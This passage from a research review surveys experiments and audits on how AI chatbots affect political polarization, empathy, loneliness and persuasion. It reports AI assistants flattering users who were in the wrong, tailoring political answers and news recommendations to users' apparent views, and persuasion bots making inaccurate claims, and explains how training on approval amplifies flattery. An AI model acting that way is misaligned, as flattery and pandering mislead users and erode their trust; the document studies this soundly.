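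In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a partner works best when it breaks expectations, for example when a Republican agrees with a Democrat. Each of the 1,983 participants picked an issue and wrote down their view. GPT-4.1 then posed as a supporter of the participant's own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. The table compares three of the groups with the group whose bot posed as a supporter of their own party and agreed with them.

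| Bot's party and opinion | Affective polarization, in points | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.3 | Other party rated 4.3 points warmer |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.1 | Own party rated 2.3 points colder |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.0 | Other party rated 2.3 points warmer |

The agreeing opponent did best, as the theory predicts. But the disagreeing opponent did about as well as the disagreeing ally, even though only the ally was surprising. Kim and colleagues point out that the disagreeing opponent's effect vanished among participants who had correctly identified the bot's opinion. This supports the theory somewhat, but excluding people based on what they noticed during the chat makes the groups less comparable. In an unplanned analysis, the two surprising partners reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more than the two predictable ones.

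Only the bots from the other party clearly increased warmth towards opponents. The bot that disagreed with people but belonged to their own party narrowed the gap in warmth between the two parties mainly by making people like their own party less.

People who talked to the agreeing opponent also came to think that the parties' positions were 9.6 points closer on a 100-point scale. The researchers had instructed the bot to agree regardless of what real supporters of that party think, so this belief may have become less accurate. Participants' own positions did not become more moderate or more extreme. Nearly all the effects had disappeared among the 1,627 people who answered again at least four weeks later.

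Researchers have also used chatbots to try to change whom people see as part of their own group. Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026), in *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, had 658 white Americans talk to GPT-4o, which presented Latin American immigrants as fellow Americans, as both Latin American and American, or as a separate group. A control group talked about technology. The first two versions made people less inclined to see immigrants as separate and more willing to act on their behalf. Neither had a significant direct effect on participants' behavior or their beliefs about diversity.

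### Arguing as an exercise

In most of these trials the bot supplied the arguments. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had participants supply more of the arguments themselves. They asked 469 Americans to argue with GPT-5.1, either for their own view or, as devil's advocate, against it. Another 58 people instead wrote an essay for or against their own view. A second session on a new topic followed two weeks later.

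Immediately after talking with the bot, participants who had argued for their own view had moved 0.20 SD further towards the other side's opinion than those who had played devil's advocate. They had also narrowed the gap between their ratings of supporters and opponents by 0.21 SD more. Studies of classroom debates had suggested that playing devil's advocate would open people's minds more. The results probably differed because participants who argued for their own view heard the opposing case from the bot, while the devil's advocates heard a fluent defence of what they already believed. Playing devil's advocate worked better when the bot looked for common ground than when it tried to win.

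Overall, arguing with the AI did not reduce hostility significantly more than writing an essay. With only 58 essay writers, the margin of error is about ±0.27 SD, so the AI could still have a modest advantage. The improvement in ratings of opponents had disappeared by the start of the second session, but the new ratings were about a different topic, so the improvement may have lasted for opponents on the first topic.

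This trial also measured empathy. People who argued for their own view with the bot reported understanding the other side better during the session than people who argued for their own view in an essay (by 0.74 SD). People who played devil's advocate with the bot reported understanding the other side less well than those who did so in an essay (by 0.53 SD).

Zhu and colleagues also used the perspective-taking scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, on which American students' scores had fallen and then recovered. In the two weeks between sessions, the devil's advocates' scores rose by 0.58 points, equivalent to roughly half a step on one of the scale's seven items. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and neither group's score changed significantly over the whole study. The trial is therefore weak evidence that arguing with a bot makes people more empathic in general.

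### Agreement, warmth and liking the bot

The table separates the three results for the trials in which a bot stood in for an opponent.

| Bot's task | Opinions | Warmth towards human opponents | Liking the bot | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue against people's most extreme view | Less extreme | Higher with the listening bot | Much higher with the listening bot than the blunt one | None |
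| Argue for the middle position on Ukraine | Closer together | No change | Lower than for the control bot | Opinions still closer after a month |
| Argue for the middle position on immigration | Nearer the middle, but no untreated group | No clear change | Higher than for humans or text | None |
| Play a typical opponent | Not a main outcome | Higher | Not compared | Mostly gone after a week |
| Play an ally or an opponent who agrees or disagrees | No change | Higher with bots from the other party | Lower than for an agreeing ally | Nearly all gone after a month |
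| Argue with people about their own view | Closer to the other side | Ratings of the two sides closer | Not reported | Gap in ratings wider again after two weeks, on a new topic |

Of the three results, movement in opinions has the best support and is the only one shown to last a month, though only for one issue. The arguments probably contributed more to it than conversation with an AI, since a written list did at least as well. Moving towards the middle of a scale is also not quite the same as agreeing. Walter chose the middle option as the target because it seemed neutral, but that option, keeping aid to Ukraine at its current level, is also a policy. A bot with different instructions could push people towards a party's position instead.

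Chatbots can make people warmer towards their human opponents, but the effect is short-lived and depends on how the bot behaves. Several randomised experiments found it immediately after the chat, some of them by comparison with an equally pleasant chat about something else, but no trial has found more than a trace a week later. The gain from Santoro and Broockman's video calls did not last either, so the effect may fade more because the conversations are brief than because one partner is an AI. None of the chatbot trials tested weekly conversations over a year.

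How much participants liked a bot was a poor guide to its effect on their attitudes. People in the Ukraine trial liked the persuasive bot less but still changed their minds. Kim and colleagues' participants were less satisfied with the agreeing opponent than with the agreeing ally, but the opponent made them warmer towards the other party. A company that wanted to reduce division but judged its assistant by user satisfaction would have picked the wrong bot in both studies.

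All participants in the trials in the table came from paid survey panels. Zhu and colleagues offered $24 an hour, but fewer than one in ten eligible panel members submitted a response, and the researchers discarded 27 per cent of the completed first sessions for poor quality. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that committed partisans may never seek out a bot that challenges them.

Researchers had also instructed the bots to argue for a moderate position, to ask questions or to speak as a Republican. A person who opens an ordinary assistant at home has given it no such instructions. In Hruschka and Appel's experiments, the bot that made people warmer towards their opponents and the one that made them colder used the same language model.

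## Experiments on flattery, persuasion and reliance

Recent experiments have found that an assistant without special instructions often sides with a user who describes a quarrel. Other researchers have tested bots that campaign for a candidate, and others have studied how using an assistant for weeks affects people's contact with each other.

### Advice about a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often assistants take the user's side. The researchers collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that each of these writers was in the wrong. Eleven language models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average. The researchers report that their result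 also held with other standards, such as the judgements of paid online workers, which matters because the forum may be a harsh judge.

Three experiments then tested how endorsement affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a bot over eight exchanges. One version of the bot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people with the endorsing bot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than people with the disapproving bot, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a single reply. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three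 quarters of those who had received disapproval.

The endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. Suppose Anna complains that Ben keeps parking across her drive. If the assistant only tells her how patient she has been, nothing prompts her to wonder whether he parks there to unload his mother's wheelchair.

No group talked to a neutral bot, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a flattering bot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. A second step removed validating language from the neutral bot's replies. After one conversation, people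 who had used the flattering bot blamed the other person no more than those who had used the neutral one, and their perspective-taking was no lower.

This null result deserves more than a footnote, because it comes from the more direct test of whether flattery reduces empathy. It doesn't contradict the finding about apologies, since a person can see the other side and still refuse to apologize. But that finding may be partly due to the disapproving bot making people more contrite than they would otherwise have been.

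### Flattery in political chat

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged their opinions made them less extreme and less certain.

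The sycophantic bots also made people more inclined to rate themselves above average on desirable traits, including empathy. This is a problem for tracking the effects of assistants with questionnaires such as the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, because flattery might raise people's scores without making them more empathic.

Conlon and Schwardmann got a contrary result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, a study of AI advice to 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. Their model was measurably sycophantic. It used flattering language and gave more reasons for what the user was already inclined to do. Even so, its advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings. The great majority of experts they surveyed had predicted otherwise.

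Both results make sense if people base their opinions partly on the balance of the arguments they know. Suppose Anna can think of four reasons for the petrol tax and one against, so 80 per cent of her reasons favour it. A mildly sycophantic assistant gives her three new reasons for the tax and two against. Although most of the assistant's reasons supported her view, only 70 per cent of her reasons (7 of 10) now favour the tax. If it had given her five reasons for the tax and none against, the share would have risen to 90 per cent. On this account, a flattering assistant makes opinions more extreme only when its arguments are more one-sided than those the user already knew.

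Compatible with this, Rathje and colleagues found that people changed their opinions because of one-sided facts but enjoyed the chat because of validation. An assistant could therefore be pleasant to its users and still tell them what the other side thinks. The balance of arguments is still only a possible explanation for the conflicting results, because the experiments also differed in subject matter.

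### How training on approval can produce flattery

AI assistants can flatter users without companies intending it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) attributes chatbots' agreeableness partly to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. The company trains a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. If people tend to prefer flattering answers, those answers will get higher scores, whether or not they help the user.

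This process can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose flattering answers win a share *p* of comparisons with plain ones. In the standard mathematical version of the method, training that fully succeeds multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by:

(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))<sup>1/β</sup>

Here β is a training setting, and higher values keep the assistant closer to its original behaviour. If flattering answers win 60 comparisons in 100 and β is 0.1, the odds of a flattering answer rise by a factor of 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58. An assistant that used to flatter half the time would then flatter about 98 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't fully reach this point and also rewards many other qualities, so the figure only illustrates how much training can amplify a preference.

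Experiments suggest that people do prefer flattering chatbots. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging bots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another bot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Cheng and colleagues' participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than disapproving ones, and were 13 per cent more inclined to return for similar advice after receiving them. Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic bots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased, so users may not recognise flattery as a fault.

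Ratings collected after one conversation can also overstate what people want in the long run. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of a language model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. After the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was 4 points, and on average over the month people did not find the warmer versions any more helpful. A company that trains on first impressions could overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth or of flattery, though the two are not the same.

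A study of 38 people who used a chatbot in their daily lives for two weeks found that storing details about a user can make a chatbot more likely to agree with that user in long conversations, according to Penn State.

Most of these measurements come from older models. Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, among others, and Ibrahim and colleagues built all their bots on GPT-4o. Companies have since released several newer generations, so the 51 per cent figure may be too high or too low for the assistants of late 2026. The experiments on people are less dated because they measured how flattery affects users when it occurs.

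### Bots that campaign

A flattering bot reinforces what the user already thinks, but a bot can also argue for whatever its operator wants. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a bot that supported one of the two leading candidates in an election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, talking for about six minutes with a bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The shifts were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Bots supporting Trump moved Harris voters towards him, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

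These effects were larger than those of most video advertisements. Lin and colleagues also found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later, so it lasted better than the effects of most of the depolarizing conversations. However, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out. Outside a study, most people might close the window, though they might resist less if the bot hid its purpose.

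Whether such a bot reduces or increases division depends on who instructs it and who talks to it. For example, if the average Trump voter is at 20 and the average Harris voter at 80 on a scale from 0 (Trump) to 100 (Harris), the gap is 60 points. It falls to 52 if everyone talks to a bot for the opposing candidate and moves 4 points towards that candidate. It grows to 68 if everyone talks to a bot for their own candidate and moves just as far towards them. Walter's bot brought opinions on Ukraine closer together because he had told it to argue for the middle option. A party could as easily instruct a bot to strengthen its own supporters' views, and people's preference for agreeable bots would make them more likely to use it. Moving towards a candidate also doesn't necessarily mean feeling warmer towards that candidate's voters.

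Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which reports three experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, the participants were in Britain, and arguments packed with facts and evidence persuaded them best. Science News adds that the most persuasive bots did not need to tell a good story or adapt to a person's beliefs.

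The researchers checked nearly half a million of the bots' claims and found that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate. David Rand, who worked on both this study and the election study, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A more likely reason is that a bot told to keep supplying more facts runs out of accurate ones.

This weakens the hope that better-informed people will dislike each other less. A voter could leave such a conversation feeling much better informed, with a dozen new claims about the other party's plans, several of them false. In a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that persuasive models can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because the models have more information about some topics than others.

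### Slanted answers to ordinary questions

A chatbot can influence opinions without openly campaigning. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues let people talk freely with a liberal, conservative or unbiased model while they worked on political questions and decisions. Petrova (2025) reports in *Just a few chats with a biased AI* that a few exchanges with a biased model were enough to sway people, whatever their own party. Knowing more about AI may have made people somewhat harder to sway.

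Even an accurate summary can have a slant. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans summaries of two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to university departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia's version, while others read one by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for either a standard summary or one with a liberal or conservative framing. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

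Readers of the standard AI summaries gave answers 0.14 standard deviations (SD) more liberal than readers of Wikipedia. The liberal framing moved answers 0.28 SD in the same direction, and the conservative framing moved them 0.13 SD the other way. GPT-4o's default slant thus had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal one.

A slant that moves everyone equally doesn't increase issue polarization. The liberal framing moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by 0.18 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale, so the distance between liberals and conservatives hardly changed. The conservative framing moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no detectable effect on liberals, which would widen the distance. Another model might have a different default slant. If conservatives used an assistant that leaned right and liberals used one that leaned left, small shifts like these could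 widen the distance between the two groups even if every summary was accurate.

### Weeks of chatbot use

An assistant could also reduce understanding between people by replacing some of their conversations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, people who used it for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less with other people and depended more on the chatbot emotionally, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels.

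This doesn't prove that chatbots make people lonely, because participants decided how long to talk, and a bad month could cause both loneliness and long chats. The researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot (text or one of two voice styles) and the kind of topic, which made small differences. For example, at equal amounts of use, people assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could discuss anything. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study also couldn't show how they would have felt without one.

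Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, made the missing comparison using the design of the Facebook deactivation studies. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day, with a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. Most participants had been using ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few for company. Only 3.2 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

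Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group, and increased the frequency of in-person interactions by 0.18 SD. It had no detectable effect on emotional state or time spent working. Only about 8 per cent of those who gave up AI mentioned turning to people instead, for example by asking relatives for recipes or trying out ideas on colleagues. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but the reduction did not depend on how much time they had spent on it each day.

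The result is plausible but not secure. About 26 per cent of the control group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the group that could earn an $80 bonus for giving up AI for two weeks. Participants also knew they had given up AI, and some may have expected this to make them more sociable. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had given up AI were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. They said they were using AI less, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no clear difference between the groups.

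People can become less lonely without understanding other groups any better. The Bosnians who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family but became colder towards other ethnic groups. If Anna asks her sister about the petrol tax instead of ChatGPT, she may enjoy the conversation more but learn less about why Ben objects to the tax. Zhao and colleagues measured how much people socialised, but not whether they socialised with anyone outside their own group.

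In two other trials, people talked to chatbots for weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging bot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with a bot had twelve conversations about personal matters, often about something unwise the user was considering, such as refusing to help someone. Participants with the flattering bot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD), although they spent as much time with other people.

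The researchers suspect that the flattering bot changed what people compared their friends with. Participants with the neutral bot felt 0.56 points better understood by the people in their lives than by the bot, but with the flattering bot this difference was only 0.13 points. The flattering bot's users did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did. They felt almost as well understood by the bot as by their friends and family, which may have made those relationships seem less special. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction only as an exploratory measure.

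Kirk and colleagues found that the warmer versions of their model made people more attached to it. People who used these versions reported more sadness when conversations ended than people who used the colder versions, by 6 points out of 100. Yet four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

Companion apps may have stronger effects than general assistants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts less interaction with other people and, through that, lower well-being. This fits the displacement theory, but prediction alone doesn't show that AI companionship causes the lower well-being.

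### Empathy from AI and from people

People still say they would rather get sympathy from another person than from an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. People valued emotional support 0.77 SD more from a human, but valued practical advice equally from both. When another 391 people talked to a bot, those given a flattering version rated its emotional support 0.54 SD higher than those given a neutral one. People can therefore get emotional support from an assistant even if they had not particularly wanted it from one.

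In one of their experiments on imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues gave all participants replies written by AI but told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants rated the replies as better and more trustworthy, and were more inclined to return to the same adviser. However, flattery swayed both groups equally. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may make them value its sympathy less, but it doesn't seem to protect them from its bad advice. *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, also found that people value a reply less when they know it came from AI.

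Experiments have compared how well people and chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes one in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger, and better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. In another, people texted every day with either a chatbot or a randomly assigned human peer, and texting with the peer reduced loneliness more. That comparison somewhat favoured the human, because the human pairs had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

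These experiments measured how it feels to receive empathy, but the old hope for communication technology was that it would make people more empathetic toward others. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that perspective-taking could suffer if flattering assistants make people's conversations with each other rarer or shallower. Their trial lasted only three weeks and found no fall in time spent with other people, so testing this idea would require following people for much longer and measuring how well they understand someone else.

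## What assistants do in everyday use

In most chatbot experiments, researchers choose the bot and the topic and pay people to talk. In everyday use, people pick their own assistant and ask it whatever they like. Studies of ordinary products come closer to everyday use, but most of them examine what assistants write, so their claims about users are usually inferences.

### How many people ask

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) says that OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million monthly users, though the companies count them differently. Those totals don't show how many people ask about politics.

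Surveys give better figures for personal matters. In early 2026, the insurer AXA and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 19,000 adults in 18 countries, and more than six in ten said they sought mental health advice from AI (Euronews, 2026). In the *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, an international survey by the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project, 67 per cent of respondents said they used AI for emotional support at least once a month, and 15 per cent said they did so daily.

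These figures count anyone who ever asks about personal matters, however small a share of their use that is. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people seldom talked to ChatGPT about such matters. Both findings can be true, because someone who asks 100 things a month, three of them about feelings, counts as a monthly user of emotional support. Neither survey figure measures how many people describe a quarrel with a particular person, where an assistant's habit of taking sides could do the most harm.

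### Moderate answers and moderate users

In a March 2026 analysis for the Financial Times, data journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that social media over-represents the radical left and right, while chatbots steer people towards moderate views. According to the news site Hvylya, he took 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, and ran several conversations on each between simulated users and the main chatbots. Half of these users had no political background, and the other half had beliefs modelled on those of real Americans. Grok steered users towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them towards the centre-left. Hardliners on both sides got answers more moderate than their own views, even when the chatbot had been told their politics.

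Burn-Murdoch observed the chatbots' answers, but he assumed their effect on people. James Rosen-Birch, a critic writing in UnHerd (2026), reports that the analysis calculated each user's later opinion as a weighted average:

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

Suppose two users start at 0 and 10 on some question, and the chatbot answers 6 to both. They end at 1.2 and 9.2, so the distance between them shrinks from 10 to 8. The distance would shrink just as much if the chatbot gave both of them any other answer, however extreme, as long as it was the same one. Under this formula, people move closer together unless the chatbot's answers to them are at least as far apart as their opinions were.

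Under the formula, a user at 8 who hears only agreement stays at 8, but Rathje and colleagues' participants became more extreme after talking to a sycophantic bot. Rosen-Birch calls the 20 per cent weight arbitrary. The study Burn-Murdoch cited used bots instructed to persuade, unlike ordinary assistants, and Rosen-Birch argues that its results don't support a general shift of that size.

An average near the centre can also mislead. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, judges and voters, and found that the models' small overall lean was the net result of extreme views on particular topics that cancelled out. Someone who asks only about guns gets the model's view on guns, which may be more extreme than its average.

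In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, Brady and Finkel replied to the Financial Times that the encouraging experiments used bots designed to challenge people. They expect advertising, which reached ChatGPT's free version in February 2026, to reward flattery instead, because flattered users stay longer. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Brady and Finkel are worried about the company's later design decisions, so nobody can check their forecast yet.

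### Different answers for different users

*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok describe different political realities to different people. The researchers had another language model play five characters, ranging from a populist right-wing activist to an anti-establishment progressive. The characters argued about immigration, elections and vaccines in three tones of voice, but never named their politics. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times in January and February 2026. ChatGPT was running on GPT-4o, which was already an old model.

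*AI Pandering* reports that the chatbots moved towards the character's initial view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations. This is weaker evidence of pandering than it seems, because the character decided for itself when it had won. Affirming characters claimed victory more often than confrontational ones, who may just have been harder to please. Some of the opposing views were also compatible. For example, a chatbot could consistently agree with both a mainstream conservative character who believed that elections should be secure and a mainstream liberal one who believed that American elections are secure.

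Questions of fact are a better test. After each conversation, the researchers asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 election. In about 60 to 70 per cent of its answers to the most right-wing character, ChatGPT said plainly that they had not, compared with more than 85 per cent for centrist and liberal characters. The softer answers typically mentioned "concerns" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to virtually every character, and Grok nearly always did. The answers therefore differed mainly in emphasis, and mostly on one disputed subject.

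The chatbots' recommendations differed much more. Grok gave 95 per cent of its recommendations of right-wing news outlets to the two conservative characters, and 81 per cent of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the two liberal ones. Restaurant suggestions varied too, with the most left-wing character receiving 39 per cent of ChatGPT's suggestions of health-food restaurants, when an even split would have been 20 per cent. A slanted reading list could matter more than a hedged answer, because it can keep influencing the user long after the chat.

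The simulated users expressed their politics more clearly than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit. They also examined 7,674 political conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored each side's vocabulary from −1 (only liberal terms, such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (only conservative ones, such as "illegal immigrant"). When a user's score was 1 point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average. Some echoing therefore happens outside simulations, though repeating a person's term is also a normal way to answer a question.

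Timoneda tested newer systems in the summer of 2026, using 7,500 scripted conversations in which only the user's political views varied. The user revealed those views in small talk, then asked a direct question and pressed twice for an answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35 per cent of its answers to strongly conservative users but in only 3 per cent of its answers to everyone else.

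Under the Financial Times formula, two users who start at 0 and 10 move to about 1.0 and 9.7 after hearing GPT-5.5's answers. The formula would count the assistant as a moderating influence even though the assistant told each user something closer to what they already thought. Scoring refusals as 5 creates another problem, because it would place a system that refuses every question in the exact centre.

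The accommodation had limits. All six systems condemned Nazism to a user who sympathised with it, and four gave nearly identical answers on climate change to sceptics and believers. But Grok 4.3's agreement with the scientific consensus averaged 9.64 out of 10 when users had revealed nothing and 6.78 when they were strongly sceptical. Such results can become outdated within months. In February, Grok 3 accommodated both sides on abortion, but by July Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives.

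### Comments on Reddit

Studying what people do with an assistant's words requires data from real users, which audits with simulated users can't provide. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked for signs of ChatGPT's influence in 6.9 million posts and comments from Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the three months before ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022 with the three months after it, then subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. They concluded that liberals' and conservatives' comments moved further apart ideologically but became less hostile.

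The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its wording with speeches in Congress. The published coefficients imply these changes after the end of November:

| Writers | Year before ChatGPT | Year of ChatGPT's launch | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal-leaning | 0.0029 towards the middle | 0.0001 away from the middle | 0.0030 away from the middle |
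| Conservative-leaning | 0.0029 towards the middle | 0.0003 towards the middle | 0.0026 away from the middle |

The political views writers expressed hardly changed when ChatGPT appeared. The estimated effect comes almost entirely from a shift towards the middle the year before, which may be an artefact of how Wang and colleagues classified people. They labelled people liberal or conservative by their comments from June to November 2021, which overlap with the first half of the comparison year. Someone who happened to sound unusually liberal that autumn would be labelled liberal, then sound less so in the winter without having changed their mind. This shift would already have happened by late 2022, so subtracting one year's change from the other's could produce apparent polarization even if ChatGPT had no effect.

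The estimated shift was largest among people who rarely commented. Wang and colleagues think these people used ChatGPT more, but their classifications are also the least reliable because they rest on only a few comments. The researchers repeated the analysis with false launch dates and found no earlier polarization. This helps rule out causes such as the midterm elections, but does not obviously solve the classification problem. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a revised version of the paper in August 2026.

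Hostility fell by about 0.004 on the researchers' measure after ChatGPT's launch. But the midterm campaign had ended three weeks earlier, and the comparison year had no such campaign. Relative to that year, hostility fell more among frequent commenters, who showed little sign of using ChatGPT, than among occasional commenters, who showed more. This doesn't fit well with the idea that ChatGPT's polite prose calmed the forum. Civil comments also don't prove that their writers like the other side.

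In the study, replies that a detection program attributed to ChatGPT matched the politics of the post they answered more closely than human replies did, whatever the writer's own earlier politics. This looks like sycophancy, but the researchers could not see the prompts, and some people may have asked ChatGPT for an agreeable reply.

### Grok as a referee

If Anna privately asks an assistant about her quarrel with Ben, he doesn't see the answer. On X, users can bring the assistant Grok into a public argument, where both sides can read its replies. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41,735 such interactions and identified ten roles that Grok played. It most often supplied information, but it also judged who was right, advocated for one side or acted as an opponent.

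Grok answered 62 per cent of requests, and half of its replies had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. *Asking Grok* (2026), which covers 169,137 replies, also finds that few people saw them. Users mostly wanted context or to check a claim. Most called on Grok only once, typically about five hours after the thread began, when many readers had presumably moved on.

A shared answer might settle a dispute about facts, or give one side something to use against the other. The published figures measure what Grok did in these arguments, but not whether anyone's opinion of their opponent improved.

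### What users say about their own beliefs

In a survey for the Collective Intelligence Project's index, 44.5 per cent of people said that using AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, and 4.8 per cent said less certain. AI was about a third as likely as social media to make them doubt their beliefs. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports that the survey covered over 2,000 people in 70 countries, and that 77 per cent wanted AI to do better at offering alternative viewpoints and corrections.

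The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* warns that an assistant can reinforce false beliefs just by being consistently agreeable. But greater certainty can also come from learning, as when a person who suspects that a medicine is safe checks with an assistant and becomes sure of it. The question was also about beliefs in general, not politics, and people are poor judges of what changed their minds. The answers are consistent with the experiments on flattery, but they would also be consistent with an assistant that is usually right.

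People's stated wish for more challenge is hard to rely on, because most people who tried three bots in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues wanted to continue with the flattering one. People may sincerely want to hear the other side but still enjoy agreement more.

### No study of a whole population

None of these studies follows a population as assistants spread and measures how groups within it feel about each other. Such a study would be difficult even with good surveys from before 2022. In Boxell and colleagues' data, Americans' ratings of the other party had been falling by about 0.6 points a year. If assistants made half the population 1 point warmer, the national average would rise by half a point, and the existing trend would cancel that rise within a year.

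A natural experiment would also be hard to find. Radio and broadband reached some places years before others, but ChatGPT became available almost at once across much of the world, so there are few places without access to compare with those that had it.

Randomised trials could measure how assistants affect individuals, though not what happens when a whole country adopts them. Zhao and colleagues blocked people's access to assistants for two weeks and asked how lonely they were. Adding a feeling thermometer to the survey would test whether giving up an assistant changes how people feel about the other political party.

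## Which mechanisms carry over to AI assistants

No study has measured how AI assistants affect empathy across a whole population, so any forecast has to rest partly on comparison with earlier technologies. Radio and social media changed feelings between groups only under certain conditions, such as when the audience was already hostile. The case that a mechanism carries over is strongest if researchers have observed it in assistants. Otherwise, it is plausible if assistants share the feature that made the mechanism work, and doubtful if they don't.

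### From engagement to approval

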